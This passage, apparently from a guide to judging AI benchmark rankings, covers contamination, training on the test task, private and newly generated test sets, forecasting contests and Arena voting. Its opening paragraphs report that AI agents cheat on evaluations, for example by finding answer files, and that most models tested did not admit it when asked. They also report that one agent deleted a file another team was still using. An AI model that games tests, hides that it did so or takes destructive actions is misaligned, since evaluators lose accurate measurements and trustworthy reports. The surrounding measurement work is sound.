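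The most recent comparison is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan keeps private. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the models that cheated least is unclear, but the gap between them and the two worst is clear. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

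A high rate is a reason to inspect a model's successful runs on coding and cybersecurity benchmarks before accepting its rank, but readers can't use the rate to correct the model's benchmark scores. Gray Swan's rates include behavior other than stealing answers. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Some cheating also earns no points. The rates have little bearing on a multiple-choice test without tools, where an agent has nowhere to look for the answer.

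Asking a model whether it cheated is not enough. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Telling models not to cheat has varying effects. The strictest instructions Kouremetis tried reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them than with no instruction. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

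Disconnecting the test environment from the internet and deleting its project histories and answer files is more effective, because it removes the opportunity to cheat. When a task needs the internet, testers can check the records of successful runs for cheating and publish two scores, one for all passes and one for passes without cheating.

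## Allowing for training on the kind of task being tested

Training on material that resembles a test can put a model ahead of other models even if it wasn't trained on the test items and can't look up the answers. A search for copied items won't reveal this training, and writing new items of the same kind won't remove its effect.

### How developers prepare a model

The simplest preparation is practice with the question format. During its main training, a language model learns to continue text, and little of that text may consist of questions with four lettered options. Small models are especially prone to choosing A whatever the question. Some developers therefore add exercises to the main training data. For example, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo mixed in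 instructions paired with good responses, and that the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering.

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without writing any exercises. Training data come from many sources, and one way to decide how much of each to use is to train trial models on different mixtures, test them on well-known benchmarks and choose the mixture that scores best. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 relied on extensive comparisons of this kind. If pages full of exam questions raise the MMLU score, the final mixture will contain more of them, even if nobody meant to teach the model to take exams.

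Coding agents practise in software environments. Each contains a task, such as repairing a broken program, along with tools and a program that scores the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. Environments built from bug reports and hidden tests give a model practice at what SWE-bench measures. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which the leading US developers pay very large sums for new environments, and their followers, many of them in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks the followers can keep up on any benchmark that an environment can reproduce or imitate.

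### Why it is legitimate but distorts rankings

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the kind of task being tested to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not try to ban such training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. A ban on preparing language models for tests would be just as hard to enforce, because developers keep their training data secret and there is no clear line between practising a task and learning a skill.

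A ranking is misleading when only some of the models have been trained on the kind of task being tested. Two models with equal chemistry knowledge might score 80% and 70% only because one of them was trained on four-option multiple-choice questions.

How much training on the test task matters depends on whether it helps with other tasks. Learning to pick the right letter is of little use outside multiple-choice tests, but training for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, probably teaches some arithmetic and reasoning that users want. A lead that comes from such training can therefore reflect a real skill, though often a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests.

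### Measuring the effect on 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models, which have had the main training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The models date from 2021 to mid-2024 and have 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them into an older and a newer group at November 2023, because technical reports began in late 2023 to mention the kinds of preparation described above.

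Newer models may also score higher because their developers used more computing power, so the comparison has to allow for that. The researchers estimated each model's training compute, C, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has far fewer parameters but trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives a similar total of 7.2 × 10²³. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

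accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU, c is the amount of compute below which models only guess, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems, with three passes over each set. When they fitted the formula again, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained far more than the newer ones, apparently because the newer models had already had most of this kind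 of training. Some older models that had scored no better than chance improved by more than ten points.

Even after so much fine-tuning, models with more training compute still scored higher, and the formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the adjusted MMLU scores. To check whether the training settings had favoured the older models, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes a model, and left the older models' settings unchanged. The gap between newer and older models on MMLU was still only half a point.

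They also tried chat models and harder benchmarks. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models at equal compute.

| Benchmark | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, 36 chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K, 36 chat models | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
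| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (ten options per question) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Among the base models, only the gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 remained statistically significant. The practice questions mostly had four options, so they taught the models little about choosing among MMLU Pro's ten. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, equal fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to a statistically insignificant 1.6. Fine-tuning therefore has to match the test's format closely to remove the advantage one model has from earlier training on the task.

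The makers of a public leaderboard chose GPQA and MuSR partly because they thought models had not yet seen the questions. Newer models still led on both, but giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed the lead. A benchmark can therefore be free of contamination and still favour the models that have trained most on the kind of task it tests.

### Separating practice from memorised answers

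These results don't prove that preparation caused the newer models' lead, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore created a lead on purpose by copying older models and fine-tuning only the copies. The prepared copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did. Their lead may have been larger because every copy had been prepared, while some newer models may have had little preparation. Further fine-tuning both groups on the same data cut the lead to 0.6 points on each benchmark, which shows that the method can undo an advantage whose cause is known.

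Contamination could also explain a lead, and the researchers tested for it by changing the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers normally don't show the model a list of options on these benchmarks. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as the model's answer. The researchers gave the models the same questions again as multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

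| Benchmark | Gap in continuation format | Gap in multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models led only when they had to choose a letter, whereas one would expect them to lead in both formats if they had memorised the answers. On MMLU, the reverse change, from multiple choice to continuation, cut their lead from about 7 points to less than one. The newer models were mainly better at multiple choice, and there was little sign that they knew more.

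Format practice explains the gap better than memorisation does. A model could in principle have memorised ARC questions along with their lettered options, which would help only in that format. But fine-tuning the older models on questions from other benchmarks' training sets closed the gap, and those questions would not have taught them the answers to particular test items.

### How equal preparation changes the order

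Fine-tuning all the models equally moved them by an average of 4.8 places in the 56-model MMLU ranking, and one model moved 16 places. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at the same compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance level. Afterwards, all three families followed almost the same curve of score against compute, so none was clearly better.

The newer models could still be an advance. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and costs much more to run. The formula includes only training compute, so it leaves out that saving.

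*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) examines whether unequal preparation also explains why benchmarks rank models differently. It ranks 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training examples.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The average tau was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 afterwards. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore ordered 76% of model pairs the same way on average before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. With 61 models there are 1,830 pairs, so the average number of disagreements fell from about 440 to about 220.

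Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The table converts some of the tau values into the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order.

| Rankings compared | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 76% | 88% |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 78% | 92% |
| Language-understanding benchmarks with each other | 77% | 88% |
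| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other benchmarks | 62% | 87% |

Before fine-tuning, two mathematics benchmarks agreed barely more often than any two benchmarks. A user who relies on one mathematics benchmark to pick a model for mathematical work may therefore be choosing the model that was trained most for that test.

Fine-tuning might itself have created the agreement, so Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models without it, by how well they predicted text from 2025 that none of them could have seen. Among base models, this ranking agreed with the fine-tuned benchmark rankings on about 89% of pairs, so the common order seems to have existed before fine-tuning. Among instruction-tuned models, agreement was only about 76%, perhaps because instruction tuning improves benchmark scores but makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

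Equal preparation also made the scores look more like the result of a single ability. One underlying factor could explain 86% of the variation, up from 70%. Uneven practice may therefore account for some of the apparent differences between models' strengths, which are a problem for single-number indices such as the ECI.

The average agreement of 88% probably overstates how well benchmarks would agree about frontier models. The largest of the 61 models is 200 times the size of the smallest, and almost any test can rank such a pair correctly, but leading models are much closer together. Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, so the figures describe only tasks where the method works.

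### A procedure for equal fine-tuning

A tester who can train all the candidates can follow these steps:

1. **Collect practice examples.** They should match the test's format as well as its subject. Remove any test items and close variants.
2. **Set some examples aside.** Use this validation set to choose between training settings, so that the test itself plays no part in the choice.
3. **Fine-tune every model on the same examples.** Try the same few learning rates for each model and keep the version that does best on the validation set. Zhang and colleagues used up to 50,000 examples, five passes and three learning rates.
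4. **Test the original and fine-tuned versions.** Use the same test setup for all of them and publish both scores.
5. **Check that the models had enough practice.** Give a copy of one model extra practice beforehand. If the copy still beats the original after both have had the equal fine-tuning, all the models need more examples.

Suppose model A scores 70% on 1,000 items as released and 82% after fine-tuning, while model B goes from 76% to 80%. B's original 6-point lead is about 3 standard errors by the formula for independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A's 2-point lead after fine-tuning is only 1.1 standard errors, which counts as a tie. A user who wants to run a model as released should choose B. A company that plans to train the model on its own examples has no reason to prefer B on these scores, and should look at price or test further.

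The adjusted ranking shows each model's potential, meaning how well it does after training for the task. It can't replace a test of the models as released, because most users never fine-tune a model. Those users are paying partly for the developer's good preparation, provided it helps with their own tasks.

### Why the method rarely works for frontier models

Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power. Even in the earlier study, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 400 hours for running the benchmarks. Fine-tuning frontier models would take far more computing time.

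Access is a harder problem, because outsiders can't train a closed model and some companies don't make it easy for customers to fine-tune one. When a company does offer fine-tuning as a service, testers can't easily check that it matches the training the other models received. Many newer benchmarks also lack practice examples, which are much harder to produce for long coding tasks than for multiple-choice questions.

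Fine-tuning can also damage a model that is already well trained. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned with their standard settings, the Qwen 2 models and four others, including Llama 3 8B, got worse, so the researchers had to lower the learning rate. A frontier model trained in thousands of carefully built environments might learn little from a dataset of ordinary examples, or even lose some skill.

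Evaluators can put worked examples in any model's prompt, but this is a weak substitute. The gaps of 7 and 19 points appeared even though every model's prompt included five worked examples before each question.

### Signs of uneven preparation among current models

*FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, provides the strongest recent example of how preparation can change a ranking. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, the best result of any general-purpose model, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 36.7%. After training on materials science, the Qwen model scored 55.4%, and its difference from Astra was within chance error. Astra didn't receive the same training, so this comparison doesn't show which model has more potential. The Qwen model's 18.7-point gain may reflect new knowledge of materials as well as practice with the type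 of question.

Training for a well-known coding benchmark may do little for other coding tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested open models that other researchers had trained on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style bugs. The models were given new tasks from Django, the source of 46% of the items in SWE-bench Verified. They had to write a missing piece of code from its description, finish a half-written piece or repair a damaged one. If the training had made them generally better at working with Django's code, they should have improved on these tasks too. Most showed little or no improvement on them or on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

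Shibaev and colleagues tested the models without the scaffolds used in training, which may have hidden some of the benefit of that training. The models were also much smaller than frontier models, whose developers usually report gains on a wide range of tests. The study gives more reason to doubt the gains of a model that improves only on SWE-bench than to doubt progress in coding generally.

For frontier models, outsiders can compare a famous test with an obscure one of a similar skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a private coding benchmark called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports these scores, with standard errors:

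| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 80.1% ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% ± 1.5 | 60.7% ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% ± 1.8 | 78.0% ± 2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% ± 2.0 | 41.7% ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% ± 2.8 | 43.8% ± 5.4 |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. The lead is still much larger on PortBench after adjusting for the bunching of scores near the top of the scale. The simple formula from item response theory, which makes this adjustment, gives an ability gap of 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6 on PortBench.

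Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also rank in opposite orders on the two coding benchmarks. Opus leads by 6 points on the famous one and GPT-5.5 leads by 17 on the private one, and both leads are more than 2.5 standard errors.

Uneven preparation could explain these results, but so could contamination, since models have seen some SWE-bench Verified tasks and their solutions. Fixing a bug and rewriting a whole program are also different jobs, and a model may be better at one of them. The table can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a small gap on SWE-bench Verified is poor evidence of a small gap in coding generally.

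Developers' choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, DeepSeek's published results put the model level with US models about two months old. CAISI's own benchmarks, which it had committed to before seeing the results, put the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek may have prepared its model for the tests it reported, or reported the tests the model happened to do well on.

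For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI since January 2026. CAISI's figure is for one model on a different set of tests, so the two estimates don't directly conflict. Lambert believes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their US rivals, but considers it naive to attribute their results to that alone. Chinese models lag far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, but do unexpectedly well on many other obscure ones.

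Closed models also seem to differ in the tasks they were trained for. Epoch AI compared models' benchmark scores with the scores its single measure of ability predicts. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

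A low score on an obscure test may reflect errors in the test rather than a lack of skill, because fewer people have checked such tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of about 32% on one physics benchmark but scored over 87% on the items that experts kept after an audit. Those items are only part of the benchmark, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, it would probably have been wrong to conclude from the 32% that the model was merely well drilled for famous physics tests.

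Someone ranking closed models should compare them on several tests of the same skill, including at least one that developers have had little reason to train models for. The tests should be chosen before the scores are seen. If the order of the models changes from test to test, an expert should first check the items on which the models lost points. If the items are sound, the ranking should list the results separately, because an average would hide that the leader depends on the test.

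## Choosing tests the models have not seen

Memorised answers are no help on test items that were written after the models were trained, or that only the testers had seen by then. Testers can get such items in five ways.

| Source of items | Why models should not know the answers | Main cost | Can it rank closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed questions | People write new ones for each edition | Experts' time | Yes |
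| Private test set | The testers never publish the items | Keeping them secret and replacing them as they leak | Yes, but the questions pass through developers' servers |
| Generated variants | A program makes new ones for each test | Computing | Yes |
| New text | Its authors published it after training ended | Computing | Only if the developer reveals the model's probabilities |
| Future events | Nobody knows the answers yet | Months of waiting | Yes |

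### New problems for each edition

First Proof, a non-profit project, tests AI systems on sets of ten research problems in mathematics. For the October 2026 edition, described in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems they had already solved, each with an unpublished proof of at most 12 pages. Each system got 24 hours and one attempt per problem, with no human help. About 30 experts then graded the anonymised solutions for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers lost points, so a system scored better by leaving a problem blank than by answering it wrongly.

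First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system an academic team built on models from several companies, solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved none for about $2,000.

Astra's seven exclusive wins over the Kimi system pass the six-item test for a real lead, but ProofCouncil's lead of two over Astra does not. The results also rank whole systems, so the software around Kimi K3 may have contributed to its failures. But the reviewers also compared Kimi K3's answers with those of older models, and found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

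The method protects well against memorised answers, although a new problem may still follow from an old theorem worded differently. Its main limit is the supply of experts. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade ten problems, and ten problems can distinguish only systems that differ widely in ability. First Proof publishes everything after each edition, so the next one, in January 2027, needs new problems.

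### Comparing one edition with the next

*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in the previous edition, when the best model got six or seven of the ten right. This is weak evidence of progress, because two problems out of ten is only about one standard error and the October problems may have been easier.

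Even test sets by the same makers can differ in difficulty. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports that the public tasks in its first version were easier than the unpublished ones, while the public tasks in its third version are harder. Discarding every question that an existing model solves will also make a new edition especially hard for that model and others like it.

Repeating some questions shows how much of a change comes from difficulty. Suppose two editions of a test have 100 questions each, 30 of them the same:

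| | Model A, spring edition | Model B, autumn edition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 repeated questions | 18 right (60%) | 18 right (60%) |
| 70 other questions | 42 right (60%) | 57 right (81%) |
| Total | 60% | 75% |

B's total is 15 points higher, but the models did equally well on the questions they both answered, so the autumn edition's other questions were probably easier. But thirty repeated questions are too few to be sure, because the gap on them has a standard error of almost 13 points by the formula for independent samples. With 300 repeated questions, the standard error would be 4 points.

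The repeated questions have to stay secret between editions. If they leak, newer models will do too well on them, and the new edition's other questions will look harder than they are. If the older models are still available, running them on the new edition is simpler.

### Private sets and how they leak

ARC-AGI-2 has two unpublished sets of 120 tasks each, called semi-private and private. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private tasks have passed through companies' servers and may have leaked, while the private ones in theory have not. A program scores each answer, so once people have designed the tasks, the main expense is running the models.

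The private set is used for a competition whose winning programs can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best program scored 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier, so private benchmarks can saturate as public ones do. Developers of closed models won't hand them over to run offline, so these models take the semi-private tests instead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private set of the third version, at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize now limits each run to $10,000 and bases each result on a single run, so the score depends partly on chance variation in the model's answers.

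A private test set can leak when its questions are sent to a developer's servers. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but if it kept the questions, it could pay people to solve them and train on the results. ARC Prize therefore requires developers to agree not to retain the data. It also turns off web search, which could spread the questions further. It still expects some leakage, so it releases a new version of the test about once a year.

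ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. Since anyone can train on the public tasks, a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked too. But the gap will also shrink if models approach the maximum on both sets.

Information can leak through repeated submissions even if no developer sees a question. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 60%, to a test of 120 tasks. If their chance errors are independent, the best version will score about 68% on average, so publishing only that score would overstate the model by about 8 points. The effect is smaller in practice, since versions of one model tend to miss the same tasks. ARC Prize tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of feedback.

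### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer can also gain access to a benchmark by paying for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, owns them, and had the solutions to all but a planned holdout set. Their agreement required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

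*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reports that critics accused OpenAI of manipulation when the details came out in January 2025. Epoch AI's statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* said that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a holdout set that was still in development.

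This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that has the problems and solutions can benefit without training on them, for example by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. OpenAI's rivals did not have the same opportunity, because Epoch AI could not share the problems with them unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's rank relative to its rivals is therefore in doubt, but the order among the rivals is unaffected.

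Epoch AI's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is weaker protection than withholding both, because OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later did better on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had held back than on those OpenAI had, which gave no sign of an advantage from access. That result is little evidence about o3, an earlier model. Epoch AI still notes on its benchmark page that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

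Benchmark organizers can accept donations from AI companies without giving them privileged access to unpublished tasks. ARC Prize and First Proof both accept such donations, but ARC Prize's policy denies sponsors this access.

### Questions generated by a program

The simplest generated tests change the numbers in a fixed template, so a question about 3 boxes of 12 eggs becomes one about 7 boxes of 15. This makes a memorised answer useless, though a model trained on the template still has an advantage. Templates also suit only a few subjects.

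ArxivRoll, introduced by Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, covers more ground by generating multiple-choice questions from new research papers in eight fields. Its program takes a passage from a paper and sets one of three tasks:

- **Sequencing:** choose the correct order for a set of shuffled sentences.
- **Cloze:** choose which of the removed sentences belongs in each gap.
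- **Prediction:** choose the real continuation of the passage over three false ones.

Liang and colleagues plan a new edition every six months. They keep the questions secret until the test, use them once and publish them afterwards so that others can check the results. No expert has to write questions or mark answers. When they generated the computer science questions 32 times from the same papers, one model's scores had a standard deviation below 1 point, so the program's random choices have little effect on the score.

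The published results are for an edition labelled 2024b and don't cover today's frontier models. On sequencing, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 49% over the eight fields, DeepSeek V3 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 43%. The reported margins of error imply that these models answered only about 35 to 50 questions per field, so Gemini's 4-point lead over DeepSeek is about one standard error.

Some scores are too low to believe. Qwen3-14B scored 5%, although the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 29% and guessing among four orders would give 25%. Liang and colleagues limited replies to 50 tokens, so a likely explanation is that some models ran out of tokens before answering.

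This also undermines their measure of how much public benchmarks overestimate a model. For one public test and one ArxivRoll test, the measure is the difference between the two scores, divided by their average. A model with 70% on the public test and 30% on ArxivRoll gets 0.8. If the reply limit cut its ArxivRoll score to 5%, it would get 1.7, and its public score would look much more inflated. Liang and colleagues find the most overestimation in the Qwen and Phi families, both of which include models with implausibly low scores. Even without this problem, the gap could mean that ordering sentences is harder than the public test.

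### Predicting text published after training

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well each model predicts newly published text, instead of asking it questions. It reports the result as a compression rate, because a program can store text in less space if it can predict what comes next.

A word to which the model gives a probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to store. A probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers pick out one of eight equally likely options. Suppose the text is "red apples", which has ten characters including the space and normally takes up 80 bits:

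| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "red" | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Probability of "apples" after "red" | 1/32 (5 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Total | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Compression rate | 10% | 5% |

Model B predicts the text better, so its rate is lower. Dividing by the text's original size makes the rates comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

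In July 2026, Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Gemma-4-31B came first with an average rate of 6.00%, ahead of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base at 6.24%. The Qwen model was better on mathematics papers (5.78% against 5.98%) but worse on news (8.25% against 7.46%), so the overall order depends on the mix of texts.

The ranking can also depend on the length of the test documents. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B predicted text near the beginning of scientific papers slightly better than Qwen3-8B-Base did, but it was worse at predicting text further into long papers.

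Ranking models by how well they compress text takes little compute and gives no advantage to models trained on question formats. Models with lower compression rates on technical text also tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Size probably explains much of this correlation, because the models range from 0.5 to 36 billion parameters and larger ones usually do better on both tests. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that compression can rank models of similar size.

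The method is currently of little use for frontier models because many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities it needs. It is also meant for base models and doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions.

A recent date doesn't guarantee new content. A news story published in July may repeat paragraphs from June, and a new program may include code copied from an old one. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates within their collection, but they can't compare it with training data they haven't seen. They acknowledge that models may have seen copies of the content, and that the stated dates for texts and the end of training may be incomplete. The risk of contamination grows as a collection ages, because newer models may train on it.

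### Forecasting events that have not happened

No model can have memorised the outcome of a future event. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval in which programs known as bots give probabilities for questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus scores the forecasts once the answers are known. On a yes-or-no question, a logarithmic rule of the kind it uses would compare two teams like this:

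| | Team A says 80%, team B says 60% |
|---|---|
| The event happens | A gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 29 points on B |
| The event doesn't happen | A loses 100 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 69 points to B |

In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value is 0.935, so equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Together, the gap and the p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be about 6 points better. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points.

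Questions change every season because Metaculus can't repeat one whose answer is known. The professionals' scores therefore serve as a baseline for comparing seasons. If a season's questions are unusually hard, they should be hard for both teams, so the gap between the teams' scores is easier to compare across seasons than either team's own score. This works only if the professionals' skill stays about the same.

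The contest between teams doesn't rank models, because a bot's result also depends on its news search and on how it combines forecasts. To compare models, Metaculus runs its own bots with the same prompt. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 came first of 65 with 11.3 points and DeepSeek V3.1 came twelfth with 5.9. Even after almost 300 questions, that gap is only about 1.8 standard errors by the formula for independent scores.

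Collecting more questions takes time, and newer models have often replaced the tested ones by the time the answers are known. Recruiting good bots also costs money. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, for example, lists $175,000 in prizes a year.

Forecasters can also do well by copying other forecasts, so Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. ForecastBench, another benchmark, gives forecasters the current betting-market price on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which makes ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the best AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. But Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it.

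Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the related objection that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but Dominus's comparison supports the objection.

### A checklist for a new benchmark

Before trusting the order of models on a new benchmark, a reader should try to answer these questions:

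1. **When did the content first appear?** Compare that date with the end of each model's training. If either date is unknown, assume that the model may have seen the content.
2. **Who has seen the questions, and who has seen the answers?** Include funders and the companies whose servers processed the test. If one developer had more access than its rivals, compare the models on items that no developer has seen.
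3. **How many versions did each developer submit?** If it chose which score to publish, that score is probably too high.
4. **How did the makers select the items?** If they removed those that one model could solve, that model is at a disadvantage.
5. **Do the models beat a trivial strategy?** On a multiple-choice test this is guessing, and on a forecasting test it may be copying the market price. A score far below guessing suggests a fault in the test setup.
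6. **Did every model take the same edition?** If not, look for repeated questions or for older models that the testers ran again.
7. **Is the lead larger than chance?** New benchmarks are often small, and many leads will turn out to be ties.
8. **Does the test measure a skill the user needs?** Putting sentences in order is a long way from doing research. Someone with a specific job in mind may do better with a test built from their own work.

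A benchmark that fails either of the first two checks deserves no more trust than an old public one. If most of the models fail the fifth check, their ranking should be ignored until the testers find out why.

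## Ranking models by users' votes

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, tests models on new questions that chatbot users write every day.

### From a prompt to a score

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where a user types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and then votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway the choice.

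Arena discards some votes before it calculates the scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), slightly under 4% come from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, for instance by asking its name. Arena also limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes around 10%. Since September 2025, it has dropped the votes of users who seem to choose arbitrarily.

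Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per model. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

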